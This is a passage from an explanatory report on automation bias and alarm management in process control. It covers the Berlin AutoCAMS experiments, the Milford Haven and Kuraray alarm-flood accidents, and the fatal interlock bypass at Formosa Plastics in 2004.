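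It is unclear whether an aid that recommends actions misleads people more than one that only gives a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues expected that it would, partly because a flight experiment published by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001 had found that wrong information about ice on the aircraft did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. The AutoCAMS experiments found no such difference in how often students accepted the aid's errors. But students with automatic repair spent less time checking than those who received only a diagnosis, and on the most complex faults they tended to open the readings and skip the test interventions. They no longer operated the controls to manage a fault, and seem to have stopped using them to check a diagnosis too.

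How an operator approves an action may also matter. Lorenz and colleagues had earlier tried a version of the aid that acted after a fixed delay unless the operator vetoed it, and its users spent more time checking. Operators with a confirm button have a reason to accept quickly, because the repair then starts sooner, but they gain nothing by hurrying when the delay is fixed. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret.

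### Looking but not seeing

Of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it. The other 7 had skipped some of the necessary readings, so a failure to check could explain only their errors.

The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis probably did not notice that the readings contradicted it. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because the contradiction was unequivocal and nearly all students with the same training but no aid drew the right conclusion. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. If they had noticed a conflict, they would probably have paused over it, even if they then decided to trust the aid.

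Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students kept checking as they had learned to, but after a long run of correct diagnoses they no longer took in what the check showed.

The researchers tested this idea in a second experiment, with 88 new students and the automatic-repair version of the aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard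 level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but could not clearly say why he had accepted its diagnosis. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had comparable gaps in their memory.

This evidence rests on only four people, who may have misremembered readings to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The log also records clicks rather than eye movements, so some students may have opened a display without really looking at it. But the timing data from the first experiment do not depend on memory, and they support the same conclusion. So does a flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), which Manzey and colleagues cite. It tracked pilots' eyes and found that they looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

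In a factory, it hardly matters whether the operator failed to look or failed to notice, because in both cases the computer would record that the operator had opened the right screens before approving the action. An auditor would see what looked like a proper review. A better record would include something the operator could know only by reading the display, such as the nitrogen flow reading. Having to enter the number might also make operators take it in, although Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

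### Practising with failures

The second experiment also tested whether one wrong diagnosis makes people more careful about the next. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half did not. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a final wrong diagnosis. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

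| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is a difference of only seven people, from nine to two. It is statistically significant, but would have missed the usual threshold if three experienced students had erred instead of two. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported the same result from the same 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two publications count as one experiment.

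The students' checking habits support the result. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The students who had seen a failure kept this up for the whole two hours, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered, and their checks did not take significantly longer.

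The researchers had also expected people to grow more careless as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they found no sign of this. Among students who had seen no failure, six erred after 5 correct diagnoses and three after 20. But two hours is a short time to become complacent, and operators may work with an aid for years before it first misleads them.

The kind of failure people practise with matters a great deal. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed the results of 23 students who used an earlier version of AutoCAMS. About half of the students trained with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and then received feedback on which faults they had caught. The rest trained with an aid that reported every fault. The researchers told both groups that the aid could fail.

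In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and, at the very end, gave one wrong diagnosis. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had not experienced missed faults in training made an omission error, failing to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had. At the second miss the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned about as much from one miss during the test as the second group had from training.

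None of this helped the students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them accepted it, with nearly equal proportions in the two groups, although the aid had already missed two faults during the test alone. They had learned to watch for faults the aid did not report, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse result, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

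This is partly sensible, because people who have seen an aid miss faults have learned something about its alarms but little about its diagnoses, and distrusting it completely would lead them to overrule correct diagnoses. But operators therefore have to practise each kind of failure separately, since a drill in which the alarm fails to sound doesn't prepare them for one that sounds but comes with the wrong diagnosis.

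In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about training. They wrote that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that experts and teams are susceptible too. The AutoCAMS results support their claim about instructions, at least if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the researchers warned every participant that the aid could be wrong and many still accepted its errors. Since everyone received the warning, the experiments cannot show whether more people would have erred without it.

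The findings on training conflict less than they appear to. Ordinary practice with a working aid mainly teaches people that the aid works. Practice with failures seems to reduce errors of the kind practised, but two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis still accepted another. These students had also seen the practice failures at most a few hours earlier, so the results don't show that such training would protect an operator months later. Until someone measures how fast the effect fades, it would be prudent to repeat the drills often and treat them as one safeguard among several.

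### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who correctly rejects a diagnosis still has to bring the process under control, possibly by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the skills this requires. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. To take over, operators need manual skill to stabilise the process and mental skill to diagnose the fault.

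Bainbridge illustrated manual skill with operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot, overcorrected and made the output swing around the target. Such skills fade without use, particularly the sense of when and how strongly to adjust a control. A former expert who has only been monitoring the process may therefore be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, this operator has lost much of the causal power despite having all the necessary controls.

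In the first AutoCAMS experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared the first block with the last, when everyone had to work without the aid again. No group had become worse at diagnosing faults. Students diagnosed them faster than in the first block, probably because they had kept practising by checking the aid's diagnoses.

The results for manual control were different. Students whose aid gave a diagnosis or a list of steps had continued to operate the controls themselves, and they kept the oxygen in range considerably better than at the start. Students with automatic repair had not operated the controls for two hours, except perhaps to check a diagnosis, and they did slightly worse than at the start.

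Manzey and colleagues call these indications weak, and the experiment measured something slightly different from what Bainbridge described. The students were beginners who had missed two hours of practice, so the result mostly shows a skill that failed to develop. Bainbridge was concerned with experts who lose a skill over a much longer time. As the researchers suggest, the experiment may well underestimate the problem in real plants, but its results don't show by how much.

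The researchers recommend a medium degree of automation as a compromise, for example an aid that lists the steps and leaves the operator to carry them out. In their data, each diagnosis took about eight seconds longer with such an aid than with automatic repair, and the oxygen stayed out of range for about 35 seconds longer. A plant where a few seconds matter might do better to automate the response and have its operators practise manual control regularly, in a simulator or when conditions are calm. The experiment did not compare these two approaches.

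### Beyond the Berlin laboratory

All of these AutoCAMS results come from one research group and from students who had known the system for a few days at most. Each student faced only one decisive wrong diagnosis in the main experiments, so one lapse of attention could decide that student's result. Mistakes in the simulation also put nobody in danger. Real operators have more experience and often work beside colleagues, but they also get tired, deal with ambiguous sensors and have seen the system give correct diagnoses for months.

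*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 newer experiments with 19,774 participants in total. About a third of the experiments were in healthcare and none were in process control or manufacturing, but they help show which of the Berlin findings are likely to hold elsewhere.

The basic finding has held up well in many occupations, where people also follow wrong recommendations that they could have rejected. Professional experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real operators would therefore probably do better than students at AutoCAMS, but they could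 still follow wrong diagnoses.

Romeo and Conti found little sign that the level of risk affects how careful people are, although a laboratory can only simulate danger. In an experiment on personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), people checked more thoroughly when they were told about the system's possible errors, but not when they were reminded of their responsibility. More thorough checking also led to better decisions, as it generally did in the Berlin experiments.

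Some evidence also supports practising with failures. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who first saw an AI system's weaknesses made fewer errors later than people who first saw its strengths, but they also underestimated what the system could do. Operators who see too many failures in drills may therefore start to overrule correct diagnoses. Trainers should probably keep the share of failures small, or at least tell operators how rare failures are in normal use.

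The newer research is less informative about looking but not seeing, because most of the experiments only count how often people agree with a wrong recommendation. That count cannot distinguish a person who never opened the evidence from one who opened it and took nothing in. For now, this part of the explanation depends mainly on the Berlin experiments and a few studies of pilots and other operators.

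Three of the studies in the review found no general tendency to follow the machine. Their participants, who included police officers and mental-health professionals, mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed and resisted advice that did not. These findings may be consistent with the AutoCAMS results, because those participants already had opinions to compare with the advice, whereas the AutoCAMS aid shows its diagnosis with the alarm, before the operator has had time to form an opinion.

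Control rooms may therefore also benefit from letting people judge before they see the machine's answer, as suggested earlier for inspectors. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions with this method and with two others, which made people wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People liked these versions less, however. In a fast-moving emergency, the seconds lost may also matter more than protection against a rare wrong diagnosis.

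## Too many alarms to act on: Milford Haven 1994 and Kuraray 2018

In the Berlin simulation, each fault set off a single red light. In a real plant, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms because it disturbs the temperature, pressure or flow in connected equipment. Operators then have to find the few alarms that matter before they can decide what to do. Operators faced this problem before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, and before a fire at the Kuraray chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 2018. Both control rooms had ways to move the plant towards a safe state. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived faster than anyone could read them. At Kuraray, the operators noticed the important alarms, but nobody had taught them when to take the step that would have helped most.

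### The storm at Milford Haven

A severe electrical storm hit the refinery on the morning of 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which supplied the neighbouring units with feed. Staff shut down the crude unit and, during the morning, all the neighbouring units except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

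The cracker's products pass through a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from the petrol. Liquid leaves this column through a control valve. That day the valve failed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid into the column until it was full. The liquid could then escape only through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns gas the refinery cannot use.

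A drum ahead of the flare is meant to catch any liquid, because the pipe beyond it is built for gas. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, explains why the drum overflowed. An automatic pump had once emptied it quickly into storage tanks. Years before the accident, the refinery replaced this with a slower system that returned the liquid to the process, which saved hydrocarbons and money. HSE found that the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

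Liquid spilled over into the drum's outlet pipe, which corrosion had weakened, and the pipe broke at an elbow. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The accident injured 26 people. Nobody died, which Marsh attributes to very few people being on site on a Sunday afternoon. The fires burned until Tuesday evening, and the refinery stayed shut for nine weeks.

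HSE counts the attempts to keep the cracker running among the failures, because staff should have shut it down. Marsh adds that they were trying to restart one of its compressors when the pipe broke. To find the fault, an operator had to work out that a valve shown as open was shut, but to stop the unit, staff only had to recognise that it was no longer behaving normally. They had already decided to stop the neighbouring units. Shutting down a cracker has its own risks, but it would have stopped liquid flowing into the full column.

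The screens made the fault hard to find because none of them gave an overview of the process. Marsh recommends displays that include a mass balance, which compares what enters a piece of equipment with what leaves it. As a hypothetical example, if 60 tonnes an hour flow into the column and 20 flow out, 40 tonnes an hour are collecting inside it, whatever the screen shows about the valve. Without such a display, operators need a reason to suspect that particular column, and then have to open the two flow readings separately and subtract one from the other.

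### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Just before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, two operators had to respond to 275 alarms in less than 11 minutes. *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites the full report on the refinery for this figure, the best known from the accident. The rate was about one alarm every 2.4 seconds, which fits the British investigators' description of one every two to three seconds. Even if the operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

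To deal with an alarm properly, an operator has to notice it, work out the cause, correct the problem and check whether the correction worked. In five seconds, an operator can read a line of text and press the button that acknowledges and silences the alarm. An operator who spent two minutes investigating one alarm would have found about 50 new ones waiting. The investigators found that at times the operators "were doing nothing but acknowledging alarms".

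Many of the 275 alarms were probably true, in the sense that the reading was outside its normal range, but a true alarm can still be useless. When a compressor stops, for example, the flow and pressure downstream of it fall, and separate alarms for those readings give the operator no new information. The few alarms that pointed to the full column or the overflowing drum looked much like the rest.

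Alarm floods have occurred in other accidents. The CSB also cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers. Twenty years after Milford Haven, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) still described alarm flooding as a significant problem in the process industries, despite efforts to improve alarm systems.

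### What deserves an alarm

Control rooms once had a physical panel with a separate light for each alarm. Every alarm cost money and took up space, so somebody had to justify it. On a computer, an extra alarm costs almost nothing, and designers began adding one to nearly every reading. Kuraray engineers described this history in a presentation a month before the fire.

The International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), a standard usually called ISA-18.2, requires an alarm to indicate a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse.

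On the bracket line described earlier, a high oil temperature would justify an alarm if the operator had ten minutes to slow the press before the gearbox was damaged. A message that the press has started would not, because the operator doesn't need to act on it. A warning two seconds before the gearbox seizes would not either, because only an automatic stop is fast enough at that point.

Engineers apply the test in a review called alarm rationalization. They go through the possible alarms one at a time, decide which to keep and record the reason for each decision. They also set priorities, usually by how bad the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. Priorities help only if few alarms get the highest one. Marsh lists poor prioritization among the root causes at Milford Haven and recommends documenting how operators should respond to every safety-critical alarm.

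A review of this kind removes alarms that are never useful. Others are useful in normal operation but redundant during an upset, and engineers can suppress these automatically. In a state-based system, the software registers that the compressor has stopped and withholds the alarms for low flow and low pressure that necessarily follow. This is safer than letting operators silence alarms themselves, because the alarms return when the compressor restarts. It still depends on the engineers having correctly predicted which alarms will be redundant. If the flow is low because a pipe has broken, and the compressor happens to be off, the system may hide the one sign of the leak. (AI systems that rank or explain alarms, discussed in a later section, face the same difficulty.)

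ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them, for example, more than ten in ten minutes. It also sets targets for the average alarm rate per operator. An article on ISA's website, which the CSB cites, suggests that a company should perhaps not count on a successful response above 12 alarms an hour, an average of one every five minutes.

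Two other documents cover the same ground. IEC 62682 (IEC, 2022) is an international standard that grew out of ISA-18.2 and is now in its second edition. *Alarm systems* (EEMUA, 2024), known as EEMUA 191, is a guide from an association of companies that own or operate industrial plants, and is now in its fourth edition. EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with its guide. The current edition of ISA-18.2 is the oldest of the three, and ISA says its committee is starting work on a third revision. For British plants, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists an earlier edition of the IEC standard as relevant good practice and an earlier edition of the EEMUA guide as a related document.

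### Why operators learn to ignore alarms

Alarm floods are rare in a well-run plant, but false alarms can cause harm on an ordinary day. The press's gearbox alarm, described earlier, gave about ten false alarms for every real failure. A detector that misfires more often gives many more false alarms per real failure.

Suppose a detector regularly checks for a gas leak, and there is a leak in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector raises an alarm in 99% of checks when there is a leak and in 5% when there is none. Over 100,000 checks, the expected results are as follows.

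| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No leak | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or 1.9%, because safe checks vastly outnumber leaks. In general, if a hazard is present in a share *p* of checks, and the alarm sounds in a share *s* of the hazardous checks and a share *f* of the safe ones, the share of alarms that are real is

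*p·s* / (*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

There is an even chance that an operator's first 35 alarms with this detector will all be false. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the operator will spend more than four hours on false alarms, on average, for each leak found. A colleague who dismisses every alarm without checking it will be right 98% of the time and will seem to get more done.

For a single alarm, the colleague's habit is hard to defend. A five-minute check is worthwhile if an undetected leak would cost more than about 51 times as much, as it surely would in a chemical plant. But operators have many alarms to handle, and checking the least reliable detector takes time from everything else, so they learn which alarms they can ignore.

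The habit becomes much more dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a storm damages the pipework, so that a leak is present in 1 of every 10 checks. The detector works as before, but 69% of its alarms are now real. An operator who has correctly learned over the years that this alarm is nearly always false will now usually be wrong to ignore it.

The next table compares three ways of improving the original detector.

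| Detector | Alarms that are real | Leaks missed in 100,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.9% | 1 |
| Catches every leak | 2.0% | 0 |
| False alarm in 0.5% of safe checks instead of 5% | 16.5% | 1 |
| Two independent detectors that must both respond | 28% | 2 |

Making the detector more sensitive barely changes what operators experience. Requiring two detectors to trigger before an alarm sounds makes alarms far more believable, but the system then misses twice as many leaks. It may still be safer, because if operators investigated 90% of the two-detector alarms but only 20% of the original ones, they would find about 88 leaks instead of 20. The actual gain would be smaller, since real detectors are seldom fully independent and steam or dust that interferes with one will often interfere with its neighbour.

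### High pressure at Kuraray

The Kuraray plant in Pasadena uses ethylene, a highly flammable gas, to make a plastic for food packaging. In May 2018, staff were restarting Reactor 2 after a maintenance shutdown. The reactor's emergency relief system was designed to release gas at 740 pounds per square inch (psi). The plant's other three reactors could withstand more pressure, and their relief systems were set to 1,150 psi.

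During the night, chilled liquid was circulating through the reactor's heat exchanger, which doesn't normally happen until much later in a startup. This condensed some of the ethylene, which collected as a liquid in the reactor. At about 7 a.m. a supervisor noticed that the reactor was at 17 °F (−8 °C) and told an operator to stop the cooling. The operator then added steam to warm the reactor. The liquid ethylene began to evaporate, which raised the pressure. The operators were also following nightly instructions from management to raise the pressure to 595 psi, although the written procedure allowed only 495 psi while they were heating the reactor.

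An interlock should have shut off the feeds and turned the cooling fully on at 640 psi. But earlier that morning, the operator had triggered the interlock by hand and then switched it off while trying to find out why methanol would not drain from the reactor. The methanol was not draining because a manual valve was closed. Staff opened it and continued the startup with the interlock still off.

The first high-pressure alarm sounded at 8:51, at 620 psi, and the second at 9:01, at 640 psi. An operator acknowledged both. By 10:05 the pressure had reached 703 psi, and the supervisor asked a second operator to take over the reactor for the next step of the startup. This operator noticed that the pressure was about 710 psi and, at 10:15, opened a valve to send more gas to the flare. At 10:28 the relief system opened at about 719 psi. Such equipment can open a few per cent above or below its set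 pressure.

Just over a tonne of ethylene blew out through a horizontal pipe towards contractors working nearby, and their welding probably ignited it. The fire injured 23 people. CSB investigators named the direction of that pipe as the cause of the accident. If the pipe had released the gas to a safe place, the same mistakes in the control room would probably have hurt nobody. The operators' response to the alarms helps explain why the relief system opened.

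### What the alarms called for

Kuraray's operating procedures did not specify how to respond to either high-pressure alarm. A spreadsheet with hundreds of operating limits did list what to do about excess pressure in Reactor 2, but an operator told investigators that it was difficult to search. The spreadsheet also set the limit at 740 psi, so the relief system opened before the pressure reached that limit. The table compares the listed steps with what the operators did.

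| Step in the spreadsheet | What happened on 19 May |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the ethylene feed | An operator did this at 8:46, before the first alarm |
| Increase the flow of chilled liquid | Nobody did, and the interlock that would have done it was off |
| Increase the flow of water through the reactor's jacket | Nobody increased the cooling, and an operator kept heating the water |
| Send gas to the flare through the pressure control valve | The operators did this repeatedly but limited the flow |
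| Send gas to the flare through the emergency valve | Nobody did until after the fire had started |

The operators responded to the alarms, adjusting the flow of gas to the flare 14 times after the second one. They held the flow back because the plant's environmental permit limited how much ethylene could go to the flare. When the plant approached that limit, the control system displayed an instruction to reduce the flow. It displayed no instructions for high reactor pressure, so the only guidance on the screen favored keeping the gas in the reactor.

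The operators probably could not have solved the problem with the pressure control valve alone. A narrow opening in the pipe restricted the flow, and according to plant records, they had the valve fully open at times. The emergency valve could have released more gas, but its switch was under a locked cap. To use it, an operator had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove a plastic lock.

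No procedure or training specified when to do this. One operator told the CSB that there was no "dead set number" and that it came down to judgement. The other said he would have used the emergency valve if he had known the pressure at which the relief system would open. Both had forgotten that Reactor 2's limit was lower than the other reactors', although the training manual mentioned it and they had 12 and 18 years of experience at the plant.

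Operators should almost certainly have opened the emergency valve at 9:01, when the pressure reached 640 psi and set off an alarm. The CSB concludes that Kuraray could have prevented the accident by training operators to respond to that alarm with predetermined steps, such as opening the emergency valve, stopping the steam and restoring the cooling. A safety review at the plant in 2015 had already recommended that the control system open the valve automatically above 640 psi. Kuraray planned to make the change before the 2018 startup, but postponed it to 2019.

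Kuraray could also have responded to the alarm without understanding the reactor, by stopping the welding and sending the contractors away. There was ample time to do so, because the relief system opened 87 minutes after the second alarm. The CSB believes Kuraray should have done this, but under the company's procedures the alarm was not a reason to evacuate anyone.

Kuraray thus discouraged the override that made the reactor safer, while the one that made it less safe was easier to carry out. Staff did not use the company's procedure for bypassing interlocks, and the startup went ahead anyway. The emergency valve, however, had a physical lock. Opening it needlessly would have burned some ethylene and perhaps exceeded the plant's permit. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had limited causal power over the pressure and lacked the epistemic access to know that they needed more.

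### How much did the flood matter?

In the three hours and 28 minutes before the Kuraray fire, the control system produced 552 alarms for two operators. If they shared the alarms equally, each received about 13 every ten minutes, more than the rate the ISA gives as an example of an alarm flood. The corresponding figure at Milford Haven was about 125. The first Kuraray operator was also starting up a distillation column and handling compressor alarms.

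Acknowledging one alarm at Kuraray silenced all of them, on every workstation. Someone trying to silence the compressor alarm could also silence a high-pressure alarm without reading it, and the CSB could not establish who had acknowledged the two critical high-pressure alarms. As in the AutoCAMS experiments, a log of the operator's clicks is poor evidence that anyone took in the information.

The CSB concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by making it harder for the operators to review the process and control the pressure. This is plausible, since a less busy operator might have looked at the pressure trend or remembered the reactor's lower limit. But the lack of a defined response was probably more important than the excess alarms. Both operators knew that the pressure was high and responded to it. With only the two pressure alarms on the screen, they would still have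 had a locked valve and no instruction to open it.

Kuraray had been reducing its alarms. In November 2016, the control system produced an average of 395 an hour, and the company then removed 64% of the alarms it had set up. It disabled a third high-pressure alarm for Reactor 2, set at 690 psi, which would have sounded before the handover at 10:05, more than 20 minutes before the relief system opened. It also disabled two low-temperature alarms, set at 25 °F and 20 °F, which would have sounded before the supervisor noticed the cold reactor, perhaps hours before.

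Nobody can tell whether the operators would have responded better to these alarms than to the other two. But a plant can come closer to its target alarm rate by deleting alarms it needs, because the rate does not depend on which alarms remain. If reviewers had asked what the operator should do about each alarm, they might have kept all three and, more importantly, defined a response to each.

### Testing fewer alarms on real operators

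Besuijen, Blickensderfer and colleagues used a simulator to test what operators would do with a better alarm system, which accident reports cannot show. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) describes the results. The participants were 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with an average of seven years' experience.

In each simulated emergency, a refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operator had to isolate that part of the plant by closing valves, shutting off pumps and sending excess gas to the flare. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, although the screen showed it as closed. This was the reverse of the fault at Milford Haven, where a shut valve appeared to be open. The operator had to find the faulty valve while still dealing with the compressor.

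Every operator went through four versions of the emergency, in random order and with a different faulty valve each time. The researchers varied two things:

- the alarm system produced either about 250 alarms or, with state-based suppression, about five;
- the operator either carried out about 120 control actions by hand or had a program that left only about eight.

The researchers used a standard questionnaire to measure how demanding the operators found the work. They also measured how much material went to the flare between the first alarm and the discovery of the faulty valve, so a slower discovery tended to mean more flaring.

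Automating the control actions reduced both workload and flaring. Cutting the alarms from 250 to five made the work feel much easier, and some operators called it a "no brainer", but about the same amount of material went to the flare. This may be because there was still no alarm for the faulty valve, which the control system registered as closed. The same might have been true at Milford Haven, where fewer alarms would have given the operators time to look for the fault, but they would still have needed a display that revealed it.

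*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), a journal article on the study, reports six emergencies per operator because it includes a third alarm system, which engineers had rationalized but which did not adapt to the state of the plant. According to its summary, both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. This seems to conflict with the unchanged flaring, but the researchers tested workload and performance together, so a large effect on workload could account for the result.

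With only 11 operators, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the alarm system on flaring. The operators also knew the automation well, since their plant had used it for about 20 years, whereas the five-alarm system was new to them. Besuijen and colleagues had told them in advance that a valve would fail. Operators in a real emergency would not know to look for a failed valve, so a flood of alarms might delay them much more than it did in the simulator.

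The stronger result for automation supports the change Kuraray made after the fire. Its control system now opens the emergency valve automatically when the second high-pressure alarm sounds. Automation suits this step because the right response to 640 psi is nearly always the same, and opening the valve needlessly does little harm. Automation would have helped less at Milford Haven. Unless its designers had given it an independent measurement, such as the level in the column, the automatic equipment would have acted on the same false reading of the valve's position that misled the operators.

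## The bypassed valve interlock at Formosa Plastics, Illinois, 2004

On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, overrode an interlock that was holding a reactor valve shut, and five people died. He probably did so because he thought he was at a different reactor. The valve had to stay shut while the reactor was running, and the interlock was working as designed, but anyone with an air hose could open the valve. At Kuraray, by contrast, a lock and a form restricted operators' access to the valve that would have made the reactor safer.

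### The wrong reactor

The factory made PVC, a plastic used for pipes and flooring, from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that also causes cancer. Workers fed liquefied vinyl chloride and water into a reactor and heated the mixture under pressure until the reaction finished. One operator stayed on the upper floor, where the reactor controls and pressure readings were. Another moved between floors and cleaned each reactor after its batch. He opened a hatch at the top, pressure-washed the walls, then went to the lower floor and opened the bottom valve and the drain valve to let the dirty water out.

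The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the accident from the wreckage and interviews with survivors, because the cleaning operator was among the dead. At about 10:30 p.m., after washing reactor D306, he went downstairs to drain it. He probably walked to D310 instead, which was in the middle of a batch. According to the board's press statement, *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007), he opened the drain valve first. The bottom valve would not open, because the interlock kept it shut whenever the reactor's pressure exceeded 10 psi, and D310 was at about 70. He disconnected the valve from its controller, plugged in an emergency air hose that bypassed the interlock, and opened the valve.

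Nearly seven tonnes of vinyl chloride escaped into the building. The shift supervisor saw material spraying from under D310 and foam about half a metre deep on the floor. Upstairs, the operators saw the pressure falling and tried to slow the release by venting the reactor. They probably thought equipment had failed, since nobody had told them about the bypass. The cloud exploded within about five minutes. Four operators died in the explosions and a fifth died two weeks later. Three other workers were badly hurt, and the plant never reopened.

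Investigators found the emergency hose still connected to D310, so there is little doubt about the bypass. The operator's reason for the bypass has to be inferred, but the evidence is good. D306 was open at the top with the washer still inside, its bottom valve was already open, and the next step in cleaning was to open the drain.

The operators had time to leave the building, and the CSB's lead investigator said evacuating would have saved lives. They could achieve little by staying, because they could operate the bottom valve only from the lower floor, where the gas was.

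### Why the bypass existed

Turning vinyl chloride into PVC gives off heat, so a reactor that loses its cooling can run away like the resin reactor described earlier. Operators would first increase the cooling, add an inhibitor and vent the reactor by hand. If those steps failed, the emergency procedure told them to connect the reactor to an empty one by opening the bottom valve and a transfer valve. This would help mix in the inhibitor, improve the cooling and give the contents more room. But the pressure would by then be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would hold the bottom valve shut. Borden Chemical, which owned the plant until 2002, added the air hose to bypass the interlock.

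The same valve therefore had to stay shut to prevent one accident and open to deal with another. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises designers to avoid this conflict. A separate emergency line with its own valve might have removed the need for a bypass.

The benefit of the bypass was also smaller than it sounds. Each reactor already had a relief device that would vent to the open air before the pressure could burst the vessel. Borden wanted to avoid such venting because it had to report by law any release of vinyl chloride to the atmosphere. Keeping this flammable carcinogen out of the air was worthwhile, but the bypass protected people from a bursting reactor only if the relief device failed. It made an outdoor release less likely but a release inside an occupied building more likely. If an indoor release does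 100 times as much harm as an outdoor one, the bypass reduces expected harm only if it prevents more than 100 outdoor releases for each indoor release it causes. That is unlikely at a plant where operators misused the bypass twice in about 60 days.

### A jammed valve or a locked one

The operator's decision was less reckless than it looks. A reactor that holds only washing water is not under pressure, so the interlock would not keep its valve shut. If he believed he was at D306, he had good reason to think the valve was faulty. The interlock was working correctly, but to him a valve it held shut looked the same as a jammed one.

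An interlock can therefore be completely reliable and still seem broken to the person it stops. Suppose a bottom valve jams once in 50 cleanings, and an operator goes to a running reactor by mistake once in 500. Over 500 cleanings, operators will find a valve that won't open about eleven times, ten because it has jammed and one because the interlock is keeping a full reactor closed. Someone who uses the hose every time will be right ten times out of eleven, but the other time may kill everyone in the building. Such an operator would learn from experience to trust the hose, but he could use it safely only if he could tell the two cases apart.

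On the lower floor at Illiopolis, the reactors stood in groups of four, and D306 and D310 had the same position within their groups. Reactors and control panels were numbered, and lamps showed whether each valve was open or shut, but nothing there showed whether a reactor was running. Operators did not normally carry radios, although those at Formosa's plants in Louisiana, Delaware and Texas had radios or an intercom. The operator had to climb the stairs to find out the pressure in a reactor, and the CSB suggests that this inconvenience may have led him to guess.

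He also had fewer people to ask. Under Borden, each area had a group leader, an experienced worker who knew how to bypass the interlock and, more importantly, when. Formosa abolished the post on the day it took over, without analysing how the change would affect safety. That left one shift supervisor for the whole plant, who had to authorise each bypass but did not have to watch it. No signal showed that someone had connected the hose, so an operator could bypass the interlock without permission and go unnoticed.

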